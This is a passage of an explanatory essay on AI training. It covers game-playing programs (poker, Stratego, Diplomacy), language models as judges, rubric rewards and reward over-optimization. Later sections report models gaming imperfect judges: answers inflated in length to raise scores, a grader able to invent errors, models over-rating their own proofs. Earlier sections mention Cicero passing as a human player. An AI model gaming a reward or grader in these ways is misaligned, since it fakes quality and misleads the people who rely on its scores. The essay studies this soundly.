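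Lee extends the argument to office work. Mathematics and programming are like walking, because training can reproduce the real task almost exactly. Nearly every other white-collar profession involves dealing with people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. Lee therefore does not expect AI to massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

The robotics results suggest that a simulation of people may not need to be exact if its designer can vary the simulated people across a range that covers how real people behave. This looks feasible for some purposes. Suppose an agent learns to sell a used bicycle to simulated buyers, each with a different maximum price between $80 and $120. The agent can learn to discover a buyer's limit through its offers, much as the puck policy discovers friction. A real buyer who would pay up to $105 falls within the range the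 agent trained on.

Real buyers also behave in ways that a maximum price doesn't capture. One might take offence at the first offer and leave, while another might show the offer to a rival seller. The designer can add only the reactions they think of or find in records to the simulator. Training with many varied buyers might also protect the agent against some reactions that nobody thought of, just as training in varied simulations helped OpenAI's robot hand cope with a rubber glove.

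But people, unlike a glove on a robot's hand, look for an agent's weaknesses. If the agent always lowers its price at the third request, buyers will learn to ask three times. Friction stays the same however often a robot exploits it, but people change their behavior in response to the agent. A range based on how they behaved before the agent arrived may therefore no longer include how they behave now.

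Testing a simulator is also harder when the situation it models happens only once. Kaufmann and colleagues found the errors that mattered in under a minute of flight, and a crash could at most have destroyed a drone. A shop with thousands of customers can similarly estimate what share of them will accept an offer. A company negotiating one large merger or a candidate in a single election has no such sample.

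Swift raced against people too, but its simulator did not include them. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift to fly the course as fast as possible, with no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. Four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the other drone. Swift could still win most of the time because the fastest way around a course depends very little on the opponent. This is not true of a negotiation, where the best offer depends almost entirely on the other side.

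## Hidden information and human opponents

Poker is a small-scale version of the negotiator's problem. The value of a bet depends on the other player's cards, how they interpret the bet and how they respond. Programs have nevertheless beaten top professionals since 2017, using a different kind of search from AlphaZero's.

### Why looking ahead fails

AlphaZero's search assumes that every position has a value, which its network can estimate. Hidden information undermines this assumption, as Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, show with a version of rock-paper-scissors. The winner gets one point from the loser, or two points if either player chose scissors:

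| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The best policy for both players is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this mix, every move earns zero on average. Rock, for example, loses one point 40% of the time and wins two points 20% of the time, so it averages −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. Neither player can gain by switching to another policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

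Suppose a program looks one move ahead with a perfect value function. It finds that rock, paper and scissors are each worth 0, and it can't work out the 40-40-20 mix from those values. They give it no reason not to play rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would play paper and win a point per game. Rock is worth 0 only if the program doesn't play it too often. In chess, by contrast, a winning move still wins if the opponent knows it is coming.

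The same problem affects a value network for poker. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that if the network's input is only the betting so far, the position has no well-defined value. Adding the player's own card doesn't help, because the opponent can't see that card and so can't respond to it. The input needs to include what each side could believe about the other's cards.

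### Regret minimization

Programs can find the right mix by regret minimization. A move's regret is how much more a player would have earned so far by always choosing that move. Each round has three steps:

1. Calculate what each move would have earned against the opponent's current mix, and subtract what the player's own mix earned.
2. Add the result to the move's running total.
3. In the next round, choose moves in proportion to their totals, leaving out any move whose total is negative.

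The table follows two players who start by choosing each move a third of the time. Their mixes always match each other, so each player earns zero on average and step 1 has nothing to subtract. All figures are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Mix | What each move would have earned | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 | 0.33, −0.33, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −2 | 0.33, 0.67, −2 |
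| 3 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | −0.67, 0.33, 0.67 | −0.33, 1, −1.33 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 2 | −1.33, 1, 0.67 |

In round 5 the players choose paper 60% of the time and scissors 40%. The mix keeps swinging, but its average over all rounds approaches 40-40-20. The guaranteed upper limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving that limit takes four times as many rounds.

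Poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization, which keeps separate regret totals for every situation a player can distinguish. For example, it keeps one set of totals for a player facing a raise with a pair of sevens and another for a player facing the same raise with an ace and a king.

### Searching over beliefs

Running this procedure on a whole game takes a lot of computation, so it would be better to search only a few moves ahead, as AlphaZero does. Brown and colleagues make that possible by changing what counts as a position. They imagine a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, the players can't see even their own cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, 156 numbers in all. A referee who can see the player's card then picks an action using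 the probabilities announced for that card.

Everyone can now work out how likely each player is to hold each card. For instance, if a player has announced that they will never raise with a two and then raises, everyone knows they don't have a two. The two versions are strategically identical, but the second has no private information. Its positions consist of the public events plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each of these "public belief states" has a single value, which a network can learn to estimate.

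Brown and colleagues built ReBeL on this idea. It runs regret minimization on a tree a few actions deep. The players' mixed strategies change in every round, which changes the beliefs at the far end of the tree, so the value network must re-estimate the values of those positions. The values the search produces become training data for the network.

A real opponent doesn't announce probabilities, so ReBeL has to assume some, and even a small error can matter. Suppose a search for the rock-paper-scissors game ends with an estimate that the opponent plays 41% rock, 40% paper and 19% scissors. Paper looks best, with an average gain of 0.03 points, but a program that always played paper would lose two points a game to anyone who switched to scissors. ReBeL therefore picks a round of the search at random and assumes the opponent's mix from that round. It may reply with rock in one game and paper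 in the next, but on average its replies match the equilibrium.

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combines regret minimization with a search tree that grows towards the most relevant positions, as AlphaZero's does. The same algorithm plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly invisible fugitive around London. It won 55% of its Scotland Yard games against the best earlier program, using 400 simulations per search while the other program used 10 million. But its generality made it weaker than AlphaZero at Go, where it won only 2 of their 400 games.

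### Poker professionals

Poker players measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the winning rate of strong professionals at around 5. The table shows how three programs did against professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, with one standard deviation after each margin.

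| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Four top professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 ± 2.5 |
| ReBeL (2020) | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 16.5 ± 6.9 |

Kim did best of the four professionals against Libratus, losing only 2.9 big blinds per 100 hands. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus needed over 15 million core-hours.

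Pluribus, which played six-player poker, used a simpler kind of search. It prepared several complete strategies in advance, and where its search tree ended, it let each player choose one of them for the rest of the hand, so it could not rely on its opponents continuing in one fixed way.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights. Each player can choose from more than 10³³ arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. ReBeL's network needs an input for every possibility, so its method is impractical for Stratego.

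DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, published in 2022, used no search and learned only from self-play. *Stratego Master* reports that it won 42 of 50 ranked games (84%) against people on the Gravon website and was third in the site's ranking that April. It also learned to bluff by moving weak pieces as if they were strong. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer, a co-author of the paper, expected DeepNash to do very well at a world championship, but it never played in one.

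A stronger system, Ataraxos, followed in late 2025. It replaced the complete list of possibilities with a sample (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). During self-play the software has access to the position of every piece, so a "belief network" can be trained to predict the hidden pieces from the moves so far. Before each move, Ataraxos draws likely arrangements, plays out its options under each, and uses the results for one more training update that applies only to that move.

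The self-play also had to avoid cycling through the same strategies, as the players in the rock-paper-scissors table do. Sokota and colleagues began training with large updates and a strong penalty that kept the policy from changing too much, then gradually reduced both.

Over three weeks, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. At the 2025 World Championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier industrial efforts spent millions on computation. The same techniques produced an AI that won all four of its 50-game series against leading players of Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego.

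### What equilibrium play guarantees

Niemeijer had three weeks to look for a weakness in Ataraxos, and he knew it would not adapt to him. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy has no such weakness, because it at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including one who knows the policy exactly. Ataraxos only approximates an equilibrium policy, but the approximation was evidently good enough. Neither Ataraxos nor DeepNash needed a model of how people play.

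The guarantee protects a player from losing on average but does not maximize winnings. Against someone who always plays rock, the 40-40-20 mix still earns zero on average, while always playing paper would earn a point per game. In poker and Stratego, an equilibrium policy wins mainly because people make moves that are mistakes against any sound policy. To win as much as possible, a program would have to study its opponent and accept some risk, because any departure from equilibrium can be exploited.

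With three players, an equilibrium policy may not even protect a player from losing on average. Suppose each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and if one player differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a point. If all three toss coins, everyone breaks even on average and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them start choosing heads every time, the third loses two points whenever their coin lands tails, an average loss of one point per round. The third player is still following an equilibrium policy. Always choosing heads would stop the losses, but the third player would have to notice what the other two are doing.

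Pluribus won without any such guarantee, perhaps partly because the rules of poker forbid players to team up, which leaves little room for the kind of cooperation that hurts the third coin-tosser.

Cooperative games pose a different problem, because a program that has only played with copies of itself may learn a good convention that no human partner knows. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, for example, but a driver who follows one among people who follow the other will crash. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because the players' policies still form an equilibrium when each comes from a different one.

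### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy combines both difficulties. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. A player can rarely advance without another's support, but players can break their promises.

Researchers at Meta built DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human data or negotiation. Schmid and colleagues note that it reached human level in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, its designers found that its play was incompatible with the play of programs trained on human games, and concluded that self-play alone might not be enough. For example, people often agree that England and France will both stay out of the English Channel. A program playing England that has never seen this convention may move in when France leaves the Channel empty.

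Meta's later systems kept their planning close to human play. A network first learned from recorded games how likely people were to make each move. The planner then chose moves with

probability ∝ human probability × e^(value / λ)

where the value is the search's estimate of how well a move will turn out, and λ sets how strongly the human data counts. Suppose people choose move A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the search values them at 0.40 and 0.45. With λ = 0.1, the planner still prefers A, at 59%. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B more than 98% of the time, much as an ordinary search would. The same formula can predict the other players, who will presumably look for good moves too, but human ones.

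Cicero, which Meta published in *Science* in 2022, added negotiation. It predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversation, then planned its own. It gave a language model its intended move and the move it was trying to get the other player to make. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, wrote a message consistent with those moves, and filters removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much.

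Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game. Each turn allowed only five minutes for negotiation, which probably suited a program that could write to six people at once.

This result doesn't show how much the messages contributed, because Cicero negotiated in every game. Other evidence suggests that its tactics mattered more. Two versions of Diplodocus, a related Meta system that cannot communicate, played against 62 people in a 200-game tournament without negotiation and finished first and third in the ratings. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran two dozen games of full Diplomacy between people and Cicero, and found that Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was poor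 at persuading and deceiving them. Its dialogue was good enough to arrange cooperation and to let it pass as an ordinary player in a game where silence would have been suspicious, but this is much weaker evidence that a program can persuade people.

### General language models at the table

None of the programs described so far could play a game it hadn't trained for. General language models can, but in early 2026 they were far behind the specialists. Provost and colleagues had each of 14 models play 5,000 hands of poker against GTO Wizard AI, a specialist that approximates equilibrium play. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost 136, about twice as much as a player who folds at every bet would lose.

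Some of the mistakes were very basic. GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards were the same suit in about 2% of hands. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours but reasoned as if it had a king and a queen. The models also varied their play too little. GPT-5.3 re-raised an opening bet only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold.

The benchmark hardly penalizes this second kind of mistake because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. A player can make reasonable moves with the wrong frequencies and lose nothing, just as you lose nothing by always playing rock against the 40-40-20 mix. Predictable play can be a serious weakness even when match results don't reveal it. In *NashDreamer* (2026), two programs were evenly matched when they played each other at the card game Goofspiel, but a search for the best counter-strategy found one about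 twice as exploitable as the other. An expert who studied the language models' habits could probably win more from them than GTO Wizard AI did.

By May, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 per 100 hands without help, and Li and colleagues reduced this to 5.7 by giving it expert-written advice for each situation. Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, had lost 19.4 against the same opponent, so a general model with no special poker training did better, at least by this measure. GPT-5.5 did benefit indirectly from programs that solve poker, because the advice came from players who had spent years studying equilibrium strategy.

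Models that are good at one game have not reliably been good at others. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and was one of the two best at Werewolf, but it lost money at poker over 180,000 hands. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and came fourth at chess.

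The models played only against one another, so the 31,472 games of Werewolf don't show whether any of them could fool a person. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten games, including a bargaining game, but its ratings are also relative to other models.

Experience with an opponent doesn't always help either. *Poker Arena* (2026) gave models a memory that lasted between hands, which improved GPT's play, worsened Kimi's and made no difference to Claude's.

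The best available figures for general models in Diplomacy come from *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a weaker model. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders contained errors. When nobody could negotiate, OpenAI's o3 had a clear lead of 3.1 points over Kimi-K2. With negotiation, the lead shrank to 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that o3's promises to other players held it back, though 20 games are too few to be sure.

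### What the rules and scores still supply

Bluffing, hidden information and opponents who look for weaknesses therefore don't in themselves prevent search and learning from working. But the games in this section don't test premise 3 of the argument against search and learning, that open-world tasks lack simulators and verifiers, because the games had both. Ataraxos trained on a simulator that executes millions of moves per second. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to extend to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators", a condition most negotiations don't meet.

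Straka, Lisý and Schmid had similar advantages in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agent learned a real-time strategy game with hidden territory from wins and losses alone, in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They also released a simulator that can run more than 40 million frames per second.

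A learned model can replace the rules in small games with hidden information. On a five-by-five Battleship board, *NashDreamer* won 66.7% of games against the same learning method without a world model when both had little experience, and 56.7% when both had three times as much. But its model had to predict only a short list of legal moves and their consequences. In a real negotiation, a party can propose a term nobody had thought of, bring in another bidder or walk away.

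Diplomacy is the game closest to open-ended strategy, and self-play was least sufficient there. Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy, needed records of tens of thousands of games between people, all played under the same rules and with a clear result. Companies negotiate many contracts, but comparable records are hard to collect because companies seldom publish what both sides said and the terms differ every time.

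Exercises can supply some of this structure. *PieArena* (Zhu and Cui, 2026) adapts negotiation cases from business-school courses, in which every possible deal has a known payoff for each side. A leading language model did at least as well as trained business students. The payoffs provide a clear score for training or testing, but a negotiator who gets a good price by lying can lose the next deal as a result. Zhu and Cui therefore measured deception and reputation separately, and had to rely on a judge to assess them.

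## Reward models and language models as judges

A program can score a negotiation exercise by its final price but can't work out whether the seller was honest, so Zhu and Cui needed a judge for that part. Most of what people ask language models to write, such as an apology or advice about a rash, is just as hard for a program to score. Because people can't read millions of training attempts, developers training a model on these tasks usually start with human opinions and build a second model that imitates those opinions.

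### From choices to a number

People find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A reward model turns these choices into marks. Its designers typically take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, r, for a whole answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, converts the numbers for two answers into the probability that a person prefers the first:

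P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A 1.2 and answer B 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula predicts that 69% of people would choose A. Training minimizes −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice a person made. If someone chose A, the loss is 0.37, and training widens the difference slightly. If someone chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training narrows the difference more than twice as strongly. When 690 people out of 1,000 choose A, these adjustments cancel out at a difference of about 0.8.

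Yes-or-no choices can therefore be combined into a graded score, much as wins and losses are in Go. Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the policy's answers in place of a verifier. Developers usually penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point, because the reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

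A reward model gives a score without explaining it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that these models also need many comparisons for training and tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting.

### Scoring against a rubric

Teachers have long dealt with the lack of reasons by marking against a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which a judge can check independently. Gunjal and colleagues had stronger language models write a separate rubric for each training question, based on a reference answer. A language-model judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

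reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

One of their questions concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150. Suppose a model answers: "The total requirement is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Start with about 150 mEq over four hours." With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used for each type of criterion, a judge might mark it as follows:

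| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains why only a partial correction is safe at first | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation before giving the reduced dose | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | No |
| Says what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | No |
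| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer earns 3.6 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.68. But an answer recommending all 780 mEq at once could still get 0.55 if it listed the patient's values, interpreted the base deficit and mentioned the danger of overcorrection. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle. They got better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10.

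Graded marks can be useful for training even when every answer would fail a pass-or-fail verifier. In language-model training, the model commonly generates several answers to the same question and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all of them fail, pass-or-fail rewards are identical and the model has nothing to learn from. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate that a model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts at a question will fail all eight attempts in a group 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Even then, a rubric can give a nearly correct answer a higher mark than a very poor one.

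### Why the judge need not be the better writer

A judge no stronger than the policy can still help improve it, because recognizing a good story is often easier than writing one. Suppose a model writes a good story one time in four and, when comparing a good story with a bad one, picks the good one 70% of the time. It writes two stories and keeps the one it prefers. Both are good in 6.25% of cases, and exactly one is good in 37.5%, so the share of good stories among those it keeps is 0.0625 + 0.7 × 0.375, or 32.5%. Training on the preferred stories can raise the quality of its first attempts. If the model picked the good story only half the time, the share would stay at 25%, and if it picked the bad one more often, the share would fall.

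Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, call this the generation–verification gap. They measured it on two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. Each model wrote several stories from the same prompt, compared every pair and selected a winner. GPT-5.2, the outside judge, rated the selected stories higher than single attempts, even when the model chose between only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for the larger model.

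A judge can also have information that the writer lacks. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 fairly small models as judges on pairs of answers that people had already compared. The judges agreed with the human choice 72.3% of the time on average with a basic prompt, and 79.1% when given a reference answer from GPT-4o and instructions on how to use it. An earlier prompt that supplied the same references with less guidance reached only 74.0%, so most of the gain came from the instructions.

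Expert criteria help in a similar way. On a set of 1,000 health questions, Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 23.9% after training on a judge's unaided ratings and 32.0% after training with rubrics a language model wrote without a reference answer. When the rubrics were based on reference answers, it scored 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% with rubrics written by people.

With good criteria, a small judge can train a larger model. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had leading models write detailed rubrics for about 110,000 questions, then used the rubrics to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, rose from 22.8 to 60.3 when a judge half its size applied the rubrics, and to 66.2 with a much larger judge.

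Judging an answer is no easier than producing it when the check requires redoing the work, as with adding up a long column of figures. The advantage of judging can also disappear when a model checks its own work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separately trained grader could easily find flaws. Some qualities also aren't visible in the output. Two campaign plans may read equally well even though one would lose the election, and there is no reference answer for a plan that no one has tried.

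### Results in medicine, writing and finance

Several groups have trained models this way and compared them with other methods. Many of these studies use HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and physician-written criteria that a language model applies. GPQA Diamond, by contrast, has difficult multiple-choice science questions and an answer key. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) kept Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics and varied the judge.

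| Study | Result | Compared with | Final grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | Up to 31% higher on HealthBench | Training on a judge's marks without a rubric | GPT-4o mini, with physicians' criteria |
| Gunjal and colleagues, science | Up to 7% higher on GPQA Diamond | Same | Answer key |
| Li and colleagues, medicine | 69.3 on HealthBench | 46.7 for Alibaba's own finished version | A language model, with physicians' criteria |
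| Liu and colleagues, medicine | 0.364 on HealthBench with two judges | 0.339 with the best single judge; 0.257 untrained | GPT-4o mini, with physicians' criteria |
| Motwani and colleagues, fiction | Preferred in 70.5% of comparisons | The same model before training | People |
| Bansal and colleagues, search queries | Up to 6% more answers found in the top three passages | Training on a pass-or-fail reward | A program |

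The medical gains are large, but a model graded most of them. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to judge answers in training and to grade the HealthBench test, so their model may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. Liu and colleagues' results make this less worrying. GPT-4o mini also graded their test of 1,000 HealthBench questions, but their model scored 0.296 after training with GPT-4o mini as judge, 0.310 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.317 with DeepSeek-V3.1. The smaller gains on GPQA Diamond cannot come from fitting answers to a model grader, because that test has an answer key. None of these tests measured whether patients who followed the advice got better.

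Liu and colleagues' results depended considerably on the choice of judge. With the same rubrics, final scores on the full test ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 across five judges. Averaging two judges' marks didn't help on its own. The score rose above any single judge's only when training ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most. Several judges also encouraged long answers. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the average answer grew from 1,610 to 3,869 characters, and a length penalty brought it back to 1,815 without lowering the score.

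The strongest evidence on writing is Motwani and colleagues' comparison by human readers. Their judge was a frozen copy of the model they were training, so no stronger model supplied the rewards. It compared stories in pairs, so a story that beat five of seven others on a criterion would earn 5/7 on it. Every 100 training steps they added a new criterion, which received half the total weight. With a fixed rubric, progress stopped within a few hundred steps, even as the reward kept rising.

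However, Motwani and colleagues used a small model and compared it with its own earlier version, which is fairly easy to beat. On a separate writing benchmark, the changing rubric led to a score of 80.9 and a fixed one to 80.3, so the advantage of changing the rubric may depend on the test. Li and colleagues' model narrowly beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, by 69.3 to 67.2, but scored lower than GPT-5 on both writing tests.

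There is much less evidence for finance. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, intend their method for financial questions that only specialists can judge. They had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries, turned the experts' explanations into a four-part rubric, and combined the rubric score with an automatic check of the search results. But they tested the method on general-knowledge questions with known answers. Their result supports the argument for graded rewards, but it doesn't show whether 100 expert judgments would be enough in finance.

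### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics provides the best case for replacing an exact verifier with a trained judge. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them, whereas AlphaProof had written its proofs in Lean a year earlier. DeepSeek then reached the same level with DeepSeekMath-V2 and published its training method.

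Shao and colleagues wanted to reward sound reasoning, because a model can reach the right final answer through a faulty argument. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematical experts score a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a grader to predict these scores. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it received 0.5 if it gave 0.5 to a proof the expert had scored 0.

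The grader could earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invented the error it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's explanations too, and trained a second model to check whether each alleged error was real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by this second model's rating. The average rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

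Next they trained a model to write proofs and assess its own work. Assuming a valid format, its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The second part depends on whether the model's score for its own proof matches the grader's, and on whether its explanation is sound. If the grader gives a proof 0.5 and the model has accurately described the errors, the reward is 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62. If the model rates the proof as perfect, the reward is at most 0.50. The model therefore gets a higher reward for reporting a mistake, and a still higher one for correcting it before submitting the proof.

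As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had it analyse each new proof many times and then check every alleged error several times. A proof got a low score if enough of these checks confirmed an error, and full marks if no analysis found a valid one. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It relies on a second gap in difficulty, since confirming a reported error is easier than finding one.

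For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 analyses. Repetition makes this test much stricter than a single reading. If each analysis had an independent 10% chance of noticing a given error, a proof containing it would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time, though an error the grader cannot recognize would always pass.

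Mathematical experts graded the final proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every proof that the experts accepted as complete had passed all 64 analyses. The model had usually found the real flaws in its attempts at the problems it didn't solve.

This is strong evidence against premise 4, that no stand-in is accurate enough to replace an exact verifier. But mathematics suits a judge unusually well, because everything needed to assess a proof is on the page, experts rarely disagree for long about whether it is valid, and one confirmed fatal error is enough to reject it.

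### Safety research proposals

None of this is true of a research proposal, whose value depends partly on results that nobody has yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

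The researchers often disagreed too. When they independently compared proposals for the same question, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

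The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. None of the other models was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but apparently on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Thinking longer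 also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

*TASTE* may underestimate what a well-equipped judge could do. Readers on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other but the models couldn't, and that the models wrote relatively little and had no web search. One reader calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The comparison also treats expert opinion as correct, though a proposal that experts like may still fail. Even so, a judge this close to chance would be nearly useless as a source of reward, as the example of the two stories shows.

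Models do much better at research when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks in which they designed experiments, saw the results and decided what to try next, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computation as the best human expert on each task, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks differ too much from TASTE's for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that models struggle with proposals partly because they have to predict results they cannot observe.

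## What happens when a system is optimized against an imperfect judge

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes just as it can exploit a world model's. Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on outputs that weren't selected for high scores from that judge, but training soon produces very different outputs.

Suppose a reward model learns from comparisons between answers of 50 to 300 words, where the longer answer is nearly always more informative. The model can predict people's choices well by adding a point for every 100 words. A policy trained on these scores will write 1,000 words, then 2,000, and the scores will keep rising long after readers have lost patience.

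This also happens in practice. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share of answers reaching 4,000 characters rose from 4% to 97%. On a test that cut answers off at about that length, the trained model scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. The trained model still scored higher on the full test, which allowed longer answers.

Goodhart's law is the general pattern that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In machine learning, over-optimization means pushing a stand-in score so far that real quality stops improving or gets worse.

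### The gold-model experiment

To measure over-optimization directly, people would have to grade many answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true quality of the answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model scored higher. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model to see whether they had really improved.

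They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

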